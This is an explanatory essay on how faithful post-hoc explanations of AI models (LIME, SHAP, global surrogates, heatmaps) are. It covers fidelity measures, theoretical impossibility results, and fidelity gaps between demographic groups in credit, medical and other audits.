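# How faithful post-hoc explanations of AI models are in different domains, and how to tell users about the gaps that remain

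## What a post-hoc explanation is and what fidelity means

A post-hoc explanation is an account, produced after training, of why an AI model gave the output it did. Hospitals, lenders and regulators want these explanations because many of the models in use are black boxes. Users cannot follow how a black box turns an input into an output, either because the model is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Most explanations come from a separate, simpler procedure, so they can be wrong about the model. Fidelity, which many researchers call faithfulness, is how well an explanation matches what the model does, on some stated measure.

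Suppose a lender's model estimates an applicant's risk of default at 32%, and the lender refuses everyone above 25%. An explanation of the refusal might start from the model's average output, 10%, then add 16 percentage points for the applicant's high debt and 6 for a short credit history.

*Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis*, a 2025 study of intensive-care patients, retrospectively examines a model's prediction for "Patient A". The model estimated the patient's risk of dying in hospital at 0.84. SHAP, one of the methods described below, attributed 0.31 of that estimate to the ratio of two blood proteins, C-reactive protein and albumin. The patient's high score on a bedside sepsis scale and abnormal lactate level also raised the prediction.

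Both explanations describe how a model behaved. They do not show that debt makes people default or that the protein ratio was killing Patient A. The lender claims only that the debt figure pushed this model's output up, and by more than the credit history did, which someone with access to the model can test. A more recent sepsis paper, *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups*, states that SHAP scores describe the model's behaviour on the data and do not establish that any feature causes the illness. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, also distinguish explaining a model from explaining the data it learned from.

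Both of these explanations are local, meaning that each covers one output. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all cases. Neither kind can replace the other, because a feature that matters a great deal across the whole model may hardly matter for a particular applicant, and vice versa (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*).

### How the main methods work

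Ribeiro and his co-authors introduced LIME, which needs only the ability to send inputs to the model and read what comes back.

1. Take the case in question and make thousands of altered copies, for instance by deleting random words from a text or greying out random patches of an image.
2. Run every copy through the black box and record the output.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
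4. Fit a linear model with only a few features to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the explanation.

The fit in step 4 minimises $\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,(f(z)-g(z'))^2$, where $f$ is the black box, $g$ is the linear model, $z'$ is a simplified description of the copy $z$ (which words remain), and $\pi_x(z)$ is the copy's weight. The linear model is a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the black box, in this case only near one input. Even the best fit may be poor. If the black box is highly nonlinear even close to the case, no linear model will match it well. And if a model labels sepia-toned photos as "retro", no list of image patches can explain that, because the tone is spread across the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged both limits of their method, and added that one can estimate each explanation's faithfulness from the altered copies and show the estimate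 to the user.

SHAP takes its scores from game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the model's average output and reveal the features of the case one at a time. In the loan example, revealing the debt first lifts the expected output from 10% to 24%, and the credit history then takes it to 32%, so debt gets 14 points and history 8. In the opposite order, history lifts the output to 14% and debt does the rest, which gives history 4 points and debt 18. SHAP averages over the orders, and that is where the 16 and the 6 come from. In general the score of feature $i$ is

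$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

where $F$ is the set of all features and $f(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are available. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

The scores always add up to the model's output, but this does not guarantee perfect fidelity. In the loan example, the scores imply that debt alone should bring the output to 26%, but the model gives 24%. The number of feature sets also doubles with every added feature and passes a billion at thirty features, so software approximates the average. The usual shortcuts treat the features as independent, which debt and income, or two blood markers in one patient, seldom are.

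A global surrogate is a simple model that imitates the black box across all inputs. The developer takes a large set of cases, labels each with the black box's output instead of the true answer, and trains the simple model on those labels. The simple model can be a decision tree (a flow chart of questions about the input) or an additive model, which has one curve per feature and sums them. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, tested additive surrogates on pneumonia data. They trained a neural network on measurements that medical experts had sorted into bands, then gave the surrogate only the original, unsorted measurements. The surrogate's curves correctly showed steps at the experts' cut-offs. Interactions between features are harder to capture. If the effect of debt depends on income, separate curves can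 capture some of that dependence, but the simplest version of the surrogate misses the rest.

Heatmaps explain image models by colouring the regions that mattered. One method, *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju et al., 2016), needs access to the inside of the network. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of small grids, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM computes how strongly the score for the chosen class depends on each grid, adds the grids together weighted by those strengths, and sets every negative value to zero. The result is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells covering the whole picture in the networks the paper describes. Because the negative values are removed, a heatmap for "pneumonia" leaves out whatever lowered the pneumonia score.

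A user can ask a language model to explain its own answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call these self-explanations "highly plausible, questionably faithful". The model generates the explanation by the same process as the answer, without access to information about how that process ran, and asking for an explanation may itself change the answer. However, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted a language model's behaviour better when they had its self-explanations. For the best models, the self-explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions.

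### Fidelity and accuracy

The idea of scoring an explanation against the model goes back at least to the mid-1990s. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik presented TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a neural network to build a readable version of it as a decision tree. TREPAN extends the tree at the branch that many cases reach and where the tree and the network often disagree. When there are too few real examples, it generates new ones and labels them with the network's output. Craven and Shavlik defined fidelity as the percentage of test cases on which the tree and the network give the same classification, and reported it beside accuracy, the percentage that each classifies correctly.

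| Task | Network's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Tree's fidelity to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The heart-disease network is the least accurate of the four, yet its tree has the second-highest fidelity, at 94.1%. Even at that level, the tree's prediction differs from the network's for about 18 of the 303 patients in the data. The promoter tree matches the true labels more often than it matches the predictions of the network it is supposed to explain.

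In the last column, votes look easy to explain and DNA looks hard, which could be due to the number of features just as well as the subject. The vote and heart data have 15 and 13 features, while the two DNA sets have 57 and 64.

Tan and colleagues found another way that accuracy and fidelity can differ. On the pneumonia data, a global version of SHAP predicted the true outcomes about as well as their additive trees did, but its error in reproducing the network's scores was about 30% larger. Comparing the two explanations only by how well they predicted patient outcomes would have missed this difference.

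Defining fidelity as agreement on outputs has a weakness, because a surrogate can match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model works. Rizzo and his co-authors give the example of telling zebras from salmon, which a model can do by stripes and gills or by savanna and river. A surrogate that uses stripes would agree with a model that detects savanna on nearly every ordinary photograph. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, therefore define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind the prediction. This is closer to what people want from an explanation, but nobody can observe that process directly, so researchers test for it through proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these proxies rest on different assumptions and that their results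 can vary across tasks and models, so a fidelity score means very little unless the measure is named.

Almost no explanation simple enough to read has perfect fidelity, because that would require a complete description of the model. Some researchers conclude that high-stakes decisions need models that people can read directly. Jacovi and Goldberg instead propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking when it is sufficient. They suggest that a method might be faithful enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for some question-answering task, though they did not test this.

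### Plausibility and stability

Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what a human expert expects. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, describes a flawed classifier that uses patient information in the background of an image to tell sick patients from healthy ones. A heatmap that highlights this background has low plausibility, because the tumour is elsewhere in the image. It can still have high fidelity, because the classifier does use the background.

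In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, heatmaps for models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays highlighted printed text and the markers that show which side is left or right. The researchers tested the markers' effect on the output rather than relying on how sensible the heatmaps looked. They swapped the markers between positive and negative images, measured how much the output changed, and compared that with the effect of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size.

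Some such test is necessary because a strange heatmap can come from a bad model or a bad explanation, and Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) stress in *Unifying VXAI* that a person looking at the map cannot tell which. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that fidelity tests should not involve human judgement, because people who could recognise a faithful explanation by eye would already understand the model. The sepsis study shows how easy it is to confuse plausibility with fidelity. It reports that the top SHAP features align with established sepsis biomarkers, and takes this as support for the model's clinical validity. That agreement makes the explanation plausible, but it could be just as close if SHAP had misdescribed the model.

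Lago and colleagues recommend testing plausibility before fidelity, and sending only explanations that pass both tests to clinicians for evaluation. This order saves effort, but in their own example, a developer who followed it strictly would discard the heatmap of the background text, the one that exposes the flawed classifier. Faithful explanations are worth having even when they are implausible. Ribeiro and his co-authors deliberately trained a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted it before they saw LIME explanations and 3 trusted it afterwards. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the opposite combination, a plausible but unfaithful explanation, may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who believes that a convincing explanation of a reoffending score reflects how the model reached it.

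An explanation method is stable if similar inputs get similar explanations and a second run on the same input gives the same explanation as the first. LIME draws new altered copies of the input each time, so two runs on one applicant can produce different reasons. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) calls it unstable by design, although LIME's inventors thought it fairly robust to sampling noise. Stability does not imply fidelity, since a procedure that lists debt as the reason for every refusal would be perfectly stable, whatever the model actually used. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) compared LIME and SHAP explanations of two classifiers on the same artificial data. The explanations held steady for a linear classifier but varied widely between similar inputs for a small neural network.

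### Two gaps, and the people who read explanations

Researchers use "gap" for two quantities. The fidelity shortfall is an explanation's distance from a perfect score, and the group fidelity gap is the difference in fidelity between groups. If an explanation matches a credit model for 95% of men and 91% of women, and three quarters of the applicants are men, its average fidelity is 94%. The shortfall is then 6 points and the group gap is 4. An explanation that matched the model for 85% of each group would have no group gap but a shortfall of 15 points. A residual gap is whatever remains of either quantity after someone has tried to reduce it. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, use "fidelity gap" for differences between groups. They argue that an average score can hide these gaps, and they urge developers to tell users about the ones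 that remain.

How much a remaining gap in fidelity matters depends on how the reader uses the explanation. A clinician deciding whether to act on a prediction for one patient compares the listed factors with their own judgement, so local fidelity for that patient matters most. A lender's staff use explanations to find faults in the model and to write the adverse action notice, the statement of reasons that US law requires when a lender refuses credit. A regulator compares whole systems and examines how they treat different groups, so differences in fidelity between groups are especially damaging, because a surrogate that fits one group worse than another can misstate how fair the model is.

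A patient often hears the explanation from the clinician and uses it to make sense of a recommendation. An applicant who has been refused wants to correct an error, contest the refusal, or change something before applying again. Applicants are also the worst placed to notice an unfaithful explanation, because they have only a short list of reasons and cannot query the model, whereas a clinician can at least examine the patient.

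## Choosing a measure of fidelity

Researchers have no agreed way to measure fidelity. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 publications that include automatic tests of explanations and sorted the tests into 41 groups, only some of which concern fidelity. The choice of measure matters because the same explanation can score well on one and badly on another, even when the model has only two inputs.

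Suppose a lender's model outputs 1 (approve) only if an applicant has both a steady income and a clean payment record. Half of all applicants have a steady income and half have a clean record, independently of each other, so the average output is 0.25. For an applicant who has both, revealing the income first raises the expected output from 0.25 to 0.5, and revealing the payment record then raises it to 1. Income gets 0.25 in this order and 0.5 in the opposite order. SHAP averages these, so income scores 0.375, and the payment record scores the same. The average output and the two scores add up to the model's output for this applicant, 0.25 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.

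If the applicant lost the steady income, the model's output would fall from 1 to 0. An applicant who reads these scores as effects would expect it to fall by only 0.375, to 0.625. The scores are calculated correctly, but SHAP averages over orders, including the one in which the payment record is still unknown, whereas the applicant wants to know what happens if the record stays clean and only the income changes.

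### Agreement on outputs

The simplest measure is the share of test cases on which a surrogate $g$ and the model $f$ give the same answer:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\,[\,g(x_i)=f(x_i)\,]$$

Craven and Shavlik reported the percentage of cases on which their trees agreed with the original model. To measure this, the tester runs the surrogate and the model on cases not used to build the surrogate and counts the matches. A high score means the surrogate would rarely disagree with the model on similar cases.

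High agreement scores are easy to get when a model gives the same answer most of the time. If a lender's model refuses 5% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone agrees with it 95% of the time but explains none of the refusals. It therefore helps to report the score of a surrogate that always gives the most common answer, and to report agreement on refusals separately.

Counting matching labels also loses a lot of information. The straight-line formula that best fits the two-feature model is −0.25 + 0.5 × income + 0.5 × record. With a cut-off of 0.5, it matches the model's decision for every possible applicant, so its agreement is 100%. But it gives 0.75 to applicants with both features and 0.25 to those with one, where the model gives 1 and 0. *UFO* (2023), which presents a method for explaining image models, defines three levels of agreement. The strictest requires all output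 scores to match on all possible images, the next requires this only on a chosen set of images, and the loosest requires only the predicted label to match. Someone debugging a model benefits from the full scores.

Checking whether an explanation matches the model's output at the explained case doesn't test SHAP, because SHAP scores add up to that output by construction. This is also why SHAP showed no fidelity gap between groups when Balagopalan and colleagues audited explanations on four datasets.

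Some surrogate measures omit part of the explanation shown to users. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) examines explanations that list recognisable patterns, such as stripes, with an importance score for each. Two earlier measures built a surrogate from the patterns without using the importance scores, so shuffling the scores among the patterns would not change the measured fidelity.

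### How closely a surrogate fits

For numerical outputs, the usual measure is R-squared:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i \big(f(x_i)-g(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i \big(f(x_i)-\bar f\,\big)^2}$$

Here $\bar f$ is the model's average output. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The straight-line formula above has 100% agreement but an R-squared of 0.67. For a local explanation such as LIME, the tester weights each altered copy by its closeness to the case. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, note that LIME implementations do not, to their knowledge, set aside copies for testing. The surrogate can then fit the copies it was built on better than it fits others from the same neighbourhood. Scoring it on a fresh batch of copies fixes this.

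R-squared also depends on how much the model's outputs vary. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network on Californian house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range, and measured how well a linear surrogate matched it. R-squared was about 0.65 both in that range and in the top tenth of incomes, but 0.29 in the bottom tenth. Eshbaugh concludes that the network is highly nonlinear for low incomes. That may be right, but part of the drop could occur because the network's outputs vary less for poorer households, since errors of the same size would then produce a lower R-squared. Reporting the average error in the original units would help settle this.

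A surrogate can match a model's outputs closely and still lose the accuracy that made the model worth using. Eshbaugh's network for predicting medical insurance costs had an R-squared of 0.87 against the true costs, compared with 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on the data. A linear surrogate of the network had an R-squared of 0.92 against the network's outputs, but only 0.67 against the true costs. An insurer that used this surrogate to study costs would do worse than one that used the linear model trained on the data. Eshbaugh does not report how much these figures vary over repeated runs, so their exact size is uncertain. The surrogate may do worse because much of the network's advantage lies in the 8% of the variation in its outputs that the surrogate misses.

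In the housing data, by contrast, the network's typical error rose from 0.52 in the middle of the income range to 0.93 at the top, where the surrogate predicted prices better than the network did. Fidelity stayed at about 0.65, so the fidelity score alone would not have shown that the network was predicting poorly there.

A surrogate can also fit well on average but fail on the one case the user is reading about. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, ran LIME on neural networks for 16 datasets, with ten cases from each and outputs scaled from −1 to 1. LIME's linear model differed from the network's output at the explained case in all 160 tasks. The average error per dataset ranged from 0.026 to 0.783. In 7 of the 80 classification tasks, the error exceeded 1, enough to put the case in the wrong class.

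To measure the consequences, they separate two errors for an explanation $g$ of the case $x$:

$$\text{fidelity error} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac14\big(g(z)-f(z)\big)^2\Big] \qquad \text{relevance error} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac14\big(f(z)-f(x)\big)^2 \,\Big|\, g(z)=g(x)\Big]$$

The fidelity error averages over all the neighbouring cases $z$, while the relevance error covers only those to which the explanation for $x$ also applies. Suppose a lender explains an approval by saying that the applicant's income is at least 65,000 and debt payments are at most 30% of income. A relevance error of 0.02 means that the model refuses 2% of the applicants who meet both conditions.

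On one dataset, LIME had a lower fidelity error than the exact method that Koriche and colleagues propose (0.190 against 0.227) but a much higher relevance error (0.405 against 0.225). Its relevance error was higher on 15 of the 16 datasets and equal on the other. However, Koriche and colleagues ran LIME at its default settings and had designed their own methods to do well on this measure. With ten cases per dataset and a wide spread between cases, the gap on any one dataset could be due to chance, but the consistent gap across 15 datasets is less likely to be.

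### Deletion and insertion

Feature attributions such as heatmaps do not always come with a surrogate to compare, but they do rank the features. In a deletion test, the tester removes features from the most important to the least and records the model's output for the original prediction after each step. In an insertion test, the tester starts from a blank input and restores the features in the same order. The scores are the average heights of the two curves:

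$$A_{\text{del}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(x_{\setminus k}) \qquad A_{\text{ins}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(x_{k})$$

where $x_{\setminus k}$ lacks the features removed by step $k$ and $x_k$ contains only the features restored by then. A faithful ranking should make the deletion curve fall early and the insertion curve rise early. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score. A good result shows that the output depends more on the highly ranked features than on the others, at least under the chosen way of removing them.

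That last condition is important because a model usually needs a value for every input, so "removing" a feature means replacing its value. For the approved applicant in the two-feature model, setting the income to 0 lowers the output by 1, while replacing it with the income of a randomly chosen applicant lowers the output by 0.5 on average, even though the explanation is the same in both tests. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports that for image models the choice of replacement value strongly affects the scores of explanation methods and even their ranking. A replacement that wipes out more information also tends to produce images unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output may then change because the image is strange and not because something important is missing.

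Even with a sensible replacement, a high insertion score shows only that the retained pixels are enough to produce the output along the path the tester chose (*Beyond Output Faithfulness*, 2025). The network may still process the partial image differently from the whole one.

Averaging over the whole curve also hides where an explanation succeeds. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) compares a new heatmap method with occlusion, an older method that covers parts of the image and records how the output changes. The new method scores better overall on both tests, but the occlusion curves are steeper at first, and the new method overtakes them only after about 20% of the pixels. Occlusion might be more useful to a radiologist who looks only at the brightest patches.

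The deletion and insertion tests can also disagree with each other. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) covers models that outline objects in images. Insertion tended to favour broader heatmaps and ranked the methods differently from deletion, so the researchers chose not to rank methods by insertion alone.

Whether a high or low score is better also varies between measures. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) uses the rate at which the predicted label flips, rather than the predicted probability. A faithful explanation therefore has a high deletion score and a low insertion score, the reverse of the usual convention.

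Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, seem to have got the direction wrong. They audited models that predict malnutrition in Madagascar from 83 features, with the score

$$F_k = 1-\frac{|f(x)-f(x_{\setminus k})|}{|f(x)|}$$

By this formula, a score of 1 means that removing the top features changed nothing, which is the worst possible result for the explanation, but the paper treats it as the best. Removing LIME's top three features from a neural network gave 0.984, and the paper concludes that those features are important. If the software follows the printed formula, removing them changed the output by only about 2%, and SHAP's top three features, which scored 0.839, mattered far more.

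In the same audit, the score for XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees, was about 0.62 whether the researchers removed 3 features or 82. Ralinirina and colleagues attribute this to the model's overconfidence and conclude that the measure could no longer separate good explanations from bad ones. But the score would also stay the same if the model used only three features and both explanation methods had found them. Removing three random features instead would show which is the case.

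### Randomised weights and known models

Another test asks whether an explanation depends on what the model learned. Adebayo and colleagues introduced it in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The tester explains an output, replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, and explains the same input again. The score is the similarity of the two explanations, for example the correlation between their rankings of the features:

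$$s = \text{corr}\big(E(f,x),\,E(f_{\text{random}},x)\big)$$

A method fails if it scores near 1, because that means it gives much the same explanation for a trained network and an untrained one. A procedure that attributes every refusal to debt would fail, as would a heatmap method that mostly traces the outlines of objects. But a method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would pass, so the test is useful for rejecting methods but not for choosing among those that pass.

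None of the tests so far compares an explanation with a known correct answer. A tester can make that comparison by giving the explanation method a transparent model, such as a linear formula with known coefficients, as if it were a black box. Han and colleagues propose a formal version that they call model recovery. If a method explains with linear models and the black box is itself linear, the method should return exactly that model for some choice of neighbourhood.

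A fidelity test has to compare an explanation with the quantity its method is meant to calculate. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP score is its contribution to the prediction minus its average contribution. An applicant with a below-average income therefore gets a negative score for income, even if income has a positive coefficient. A test that compared the signs of the scores and coefficients would wrongly judge the SHAP score to be unfaithful.

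More importantly, success on a simple model may not carry over to a complicated one, so a better test includes models whose features interact. On the two-feature model, SHAP correctly ranks the features as equally important. It would fail the test only if the tester also checked what it implies about changes.

### Theoretical limits

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this kind of failure is widespread. Its main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output, and linear if each feature in a model without interactions gets the score it would get on its own.

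Suppose that a user wants to tell from a feature's score whether raising the feature would raise or lower the output. Call the user's success rate on models of one kind the sensitivity and on models of the other kind the specificity, taking the worst case for each. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

which is no better than a user could do by tossing a coin. The proof shows that for any score, and any behaviour of the model near the case, some model has both. A score of +0.3 is compatible with a model in which the feature raises the output, lowers it or does nothing.

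The theorem assumes that the feature can take a continuous range of values, or at least more than a few, and that the background data includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the user cannot rule out a rich class of models, such as neural networks, that includes functions made of straight pieces. The theorem does not cover the two-feature model, which has only yes-or-no inputs, but the same problem occurs there. For an applicant with a clean record and no steady income, SHAP gives the record a score of +0.125, even though losing the clean record would leave the output at 0.

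We might learn little from a worst-case theorem about the networks people train in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and checked whether the scores predicted which way the output moved when they changed a feature slightly. SHAP was close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients, which measure the slope of the output at the case, did much better on some tabular tasks. On images, all the methods were close to guessing, but this matters less in practice because the experiment treated each pixel as a feature, and few users want to know about a single pixel. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the tabular networks had learned simpler functions. If so, the difference between tables and images comes from model complexity.

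Han and colleagues explain why different methods give different answers. They show that eight popular methods, including LIME and the common approximation of SHAP, all fit a linear model to the black box and differ only in the neighbourhood they fit and how they measure error. Let $d$ be the worst error, over all inputs, of the best possible linear model. They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that however well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d$. If the black box is linear, $d$ is zero and the limit disappears.

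Occlusion, one of the eight methods, illustrates the theorem on the two-feature model. It switches off one feature at a time, so it gives each a score of 1 and correctly predicts that losing either one would lead to rejection. But it implies an output of −1 for someone who lacks both. SHAP gets the total right but mispredicts the effect of losing one feature. The theorem means that a fidelity score needs a stated neighbourhood, and that a tester who adopts one method's neighbourhood and error measure will favour that method. It does not imply that explanations fit badly near the case being explained.

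Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, start from what a reader could rule out. Take all the models in some class that give an applicant the same output, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$, and the subset that also give the same explanation, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$. The explanation is informative if it narrows down how the model could treat other people. Formally, for a random sample $S$ of other cases,

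$$\Pr_S\big(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\big) > 0$$

where $|_S$ means the combinations of outputs that the models can produce on the sample.

SHAP fails this test when the model could be a decision tree of any depth. A SHAP score depends only on the average output and on inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can isolate those inputs and behave in any way elsewhere. Collecting any finite number of explanations does not help. Gradients are also uninformative if the model can be any smooth function. A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have reversed the decision. For complex models, it is uninformative unless it comes with a guarantee that no smaller change would do the same. With that guarantee, the applicant at least learns that everyone who differs from them by less than that change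 gets the same decision.

The results are more positive when the reader knows the model is simple. SHAP is informative for trees with a known depth limit, and gradients are informative if the model's slope is limited and cannot change too fast. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest giving readers facts about the model's complexity along with the explanation. I would not read too much into the word "informative", though.

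The proof for trees of depth $K$ relies on samples of more than $2^K$ cases, or over a million for a depth of 20, so the reader may learn very little. The negative results also use a strict standard, under which only what a reader could rule out with certainty counts. These results cover tabular data. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can still give useful hints for debugging.

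### Tying the measure to a use

An explanation can still be measured against a stated use, and several of the same researchers recommend doing so. Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the question precisely and then query the model. In the two-feature example, two queries are enough to show that losing either the income or the record would lead to rejection. Testing whether an image model reacts to a ten-pixel watermark is harder. If there is a limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 queries would detect more than 90% of the models that react, with no false alarms. A model counts as reacting if a 5% change in the pixels moves the output by more than 1%. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method works for a specific question but not for a search through everything the model might be using.

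Koriche and colleagues defend average fidelity as a measure, provided the explanation reproduces the model's output at the explained case. They proved that the relevance error is then at most $(1+e^{-\sigma})^k$ times the fidelity error, where $k$ is the number of features in the explanation and $\sigma$ measures how tightly the test cases cluster around the explained one. With five features and $\sigma = 1$, the multiplier is 4.79. In their experiments, the ratio of the two errors never exceeded 1.95 for the methods that met the condition, but it was 5.22 on one dataset for LIME, which does not meet it. Checking for a match at the explained case takes one query, and a match makes a low average error much more trustworthy.

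How much Eshbaugh's results matter also depends on what the explanation is for. Someone refused credit needs to know what the model did, even if the model was wrong, so it hardly matters to them that a surrogate predicts defaults badly. Similar errors would matter a great deal to a hospital that hopes to learn about a disease from a surrogate.

| The user's question | Suitable measure | What to check or report with it |
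|---|---|---|
| Would this simple model make the same decisions as the black box? | Agreement on new cases | The score for always giving the most common answer, and agreement among refusals |
| Does it reproduce the model's risk scores? | R-squared on new cases | The average error in the original units |
| Does the explanation fit near this person? | Weighted R-squared on fresh altered copies | The neighbourhood, and the match at the person's own case |
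| Do others who meet the stated conditions get the same result? | Relevance error | The group of cases sampled |
| Does the output depend on the highlighted features? | Deletion and insertion | The replacement value, the direction of a good score, and results for more than one replacement |
| What would happen if this feature changed? | Direct queries to the model | Which other features stay fixed |
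| Does the explanation depend on what the model learned? | Weight randomisation | That passing does not establish fidelity |
| Does the explanation method work when the answer is known? | Comparison with a transparent model | Whether the model includes interactions |
| What causes the illness or the default? | No fidelity measure | Evidence about the world, such as a trial |

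## Measuring fidelity separately for each group of people

A tester who has scored an explanation for each person can average the scores within groups as well as over everyone. Balagopalan and colleagues do this with two formulas. Let $F$ be the fidelity over everyone, such as the share of people for whom the explanation and the model agree, and let $F_j$ be the fidelity for group $j$.

The first formula finds the largest drop of any group below the average. The second takes the difference between every pair of the $G$ groups, ignores its sign, and averages over the pairs:

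$$\Delta=\max_j\,(F-F_j) \qquad \Delta^{\text{group}}=\frac{2}{G(G-1)}\sum_{k<j}|F_k-F_j|$$

Suppose a lender tests its explanations on 1,000 applicants. The explanations match the model for 760 of the 800 people in group A (95%) and 160 of the 200 in group B (80%). Overall fidelity is 92%, which looks respectable, but fidelity for group B is 12 points below that and 15 points below group A.

With two groups, the worse-served group's drop below the average equals the difference between the groups times the better-served group's share of people, here 15 × 0.8 = 12 points. If the scores were swapped, so that the 800 people in group A got explanations with 80% fidelity, overall fidelity would fall to 83% and the drop would be only 3 points, although the groups would still differ by 15 points and the worse-served group would be four times as large. A lender who reported only the drop would therefore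 understate the problem when most people get the poorer explanations.

A lender could also close the gap by making group A's explanations worse, which helps nobody. Balagopalan and colleagues expect some trade-off between narrowing the gap and keeping overall fidelity high, and suggest it may be better to pick the explanation with the highest fidelity for the worst-served group.

### An audit of four datasets

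Balagopalan and colleagues applied the formulas to models that predict income, reoffending, success in the bar exam and death in intensive care. They trained two black boxes on half of each dataset: a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, and a neural network with one hidden layer. They used another 30% of the data to build the explanations, 10% to tune them and 10% for the final test. None of the models received the attribute (sex or race) that defined the groups. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP and two global surrogates (an additive model and a shallow decision tree).

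The table gives the results for the neural networks, in percentage points. The first figure in each cell is the furthest any group falls below the average, and the second is the mean difference between pairs of groups. A match means the explanation and the network fall on the same side of a 50% cut-off.

| Prediction | People | Groups | LIME | Additive model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
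| Income above $50,000 | 48,842 | 2 sexes | 6.9 / 20.6 | 0.8 / 2.4 | 1.1 / 3.4 |
| Passing the bar exam | 20,427 | 5 racial groups | 21.4 / 12.2 | 13.5 / 7.3 | 11.5 / 7.4 |
| Death in intensive care | 21,139 | 2 sexes | 0.8 / 1.4 | 1.2 / 2.2 | 1.1 / 2.0 |
| Reoffending | 6,150 | 2 racial groups | 0.9 / 2.4 | 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.9 / 2.3 |

For LIME on the income data, the drop is a third of the difference between the sexes. By the rule above, the group with more faithful explanations must make up about a third of the people. Women are about a third of this dataset, so LIME's explanations were less faithful for men.

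On the law school data, the drop (21.4 points) exceeds the mean difference (12.2 points), which can happen only with more than two groups. The five groups in this data form ten pairs, and only four of those pairs include the worst-served group. If that group were small and the other four had equal fidelity, a drop of 21.4 points would produce a mean difference of about 9. The measured difference is larger, which suggests that the other four groups also differed from one another.

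The gaps were mostly smaller for logistic regression. LIME's largest drops below average were 0.8, 2.0, 0.4 and 0.1 points, in the order of the table, possibly because its linear explanations suit a linear model. The decision tree did less well, and the size of its gaps depended heavily on the measure. Besides accuracy, the audit used AUROC, which is the chance that the explanation scores a random person the model labels positive above a random person it labels negative. For the tree imitating the intensive-care logistic regression, the gap between the sexes was 1.2 points on accuracy but 8.1 on AUROC. The regression predicted survival for 96% of patients, so a tree could match nearly all of its labels and still rank the patients badly.

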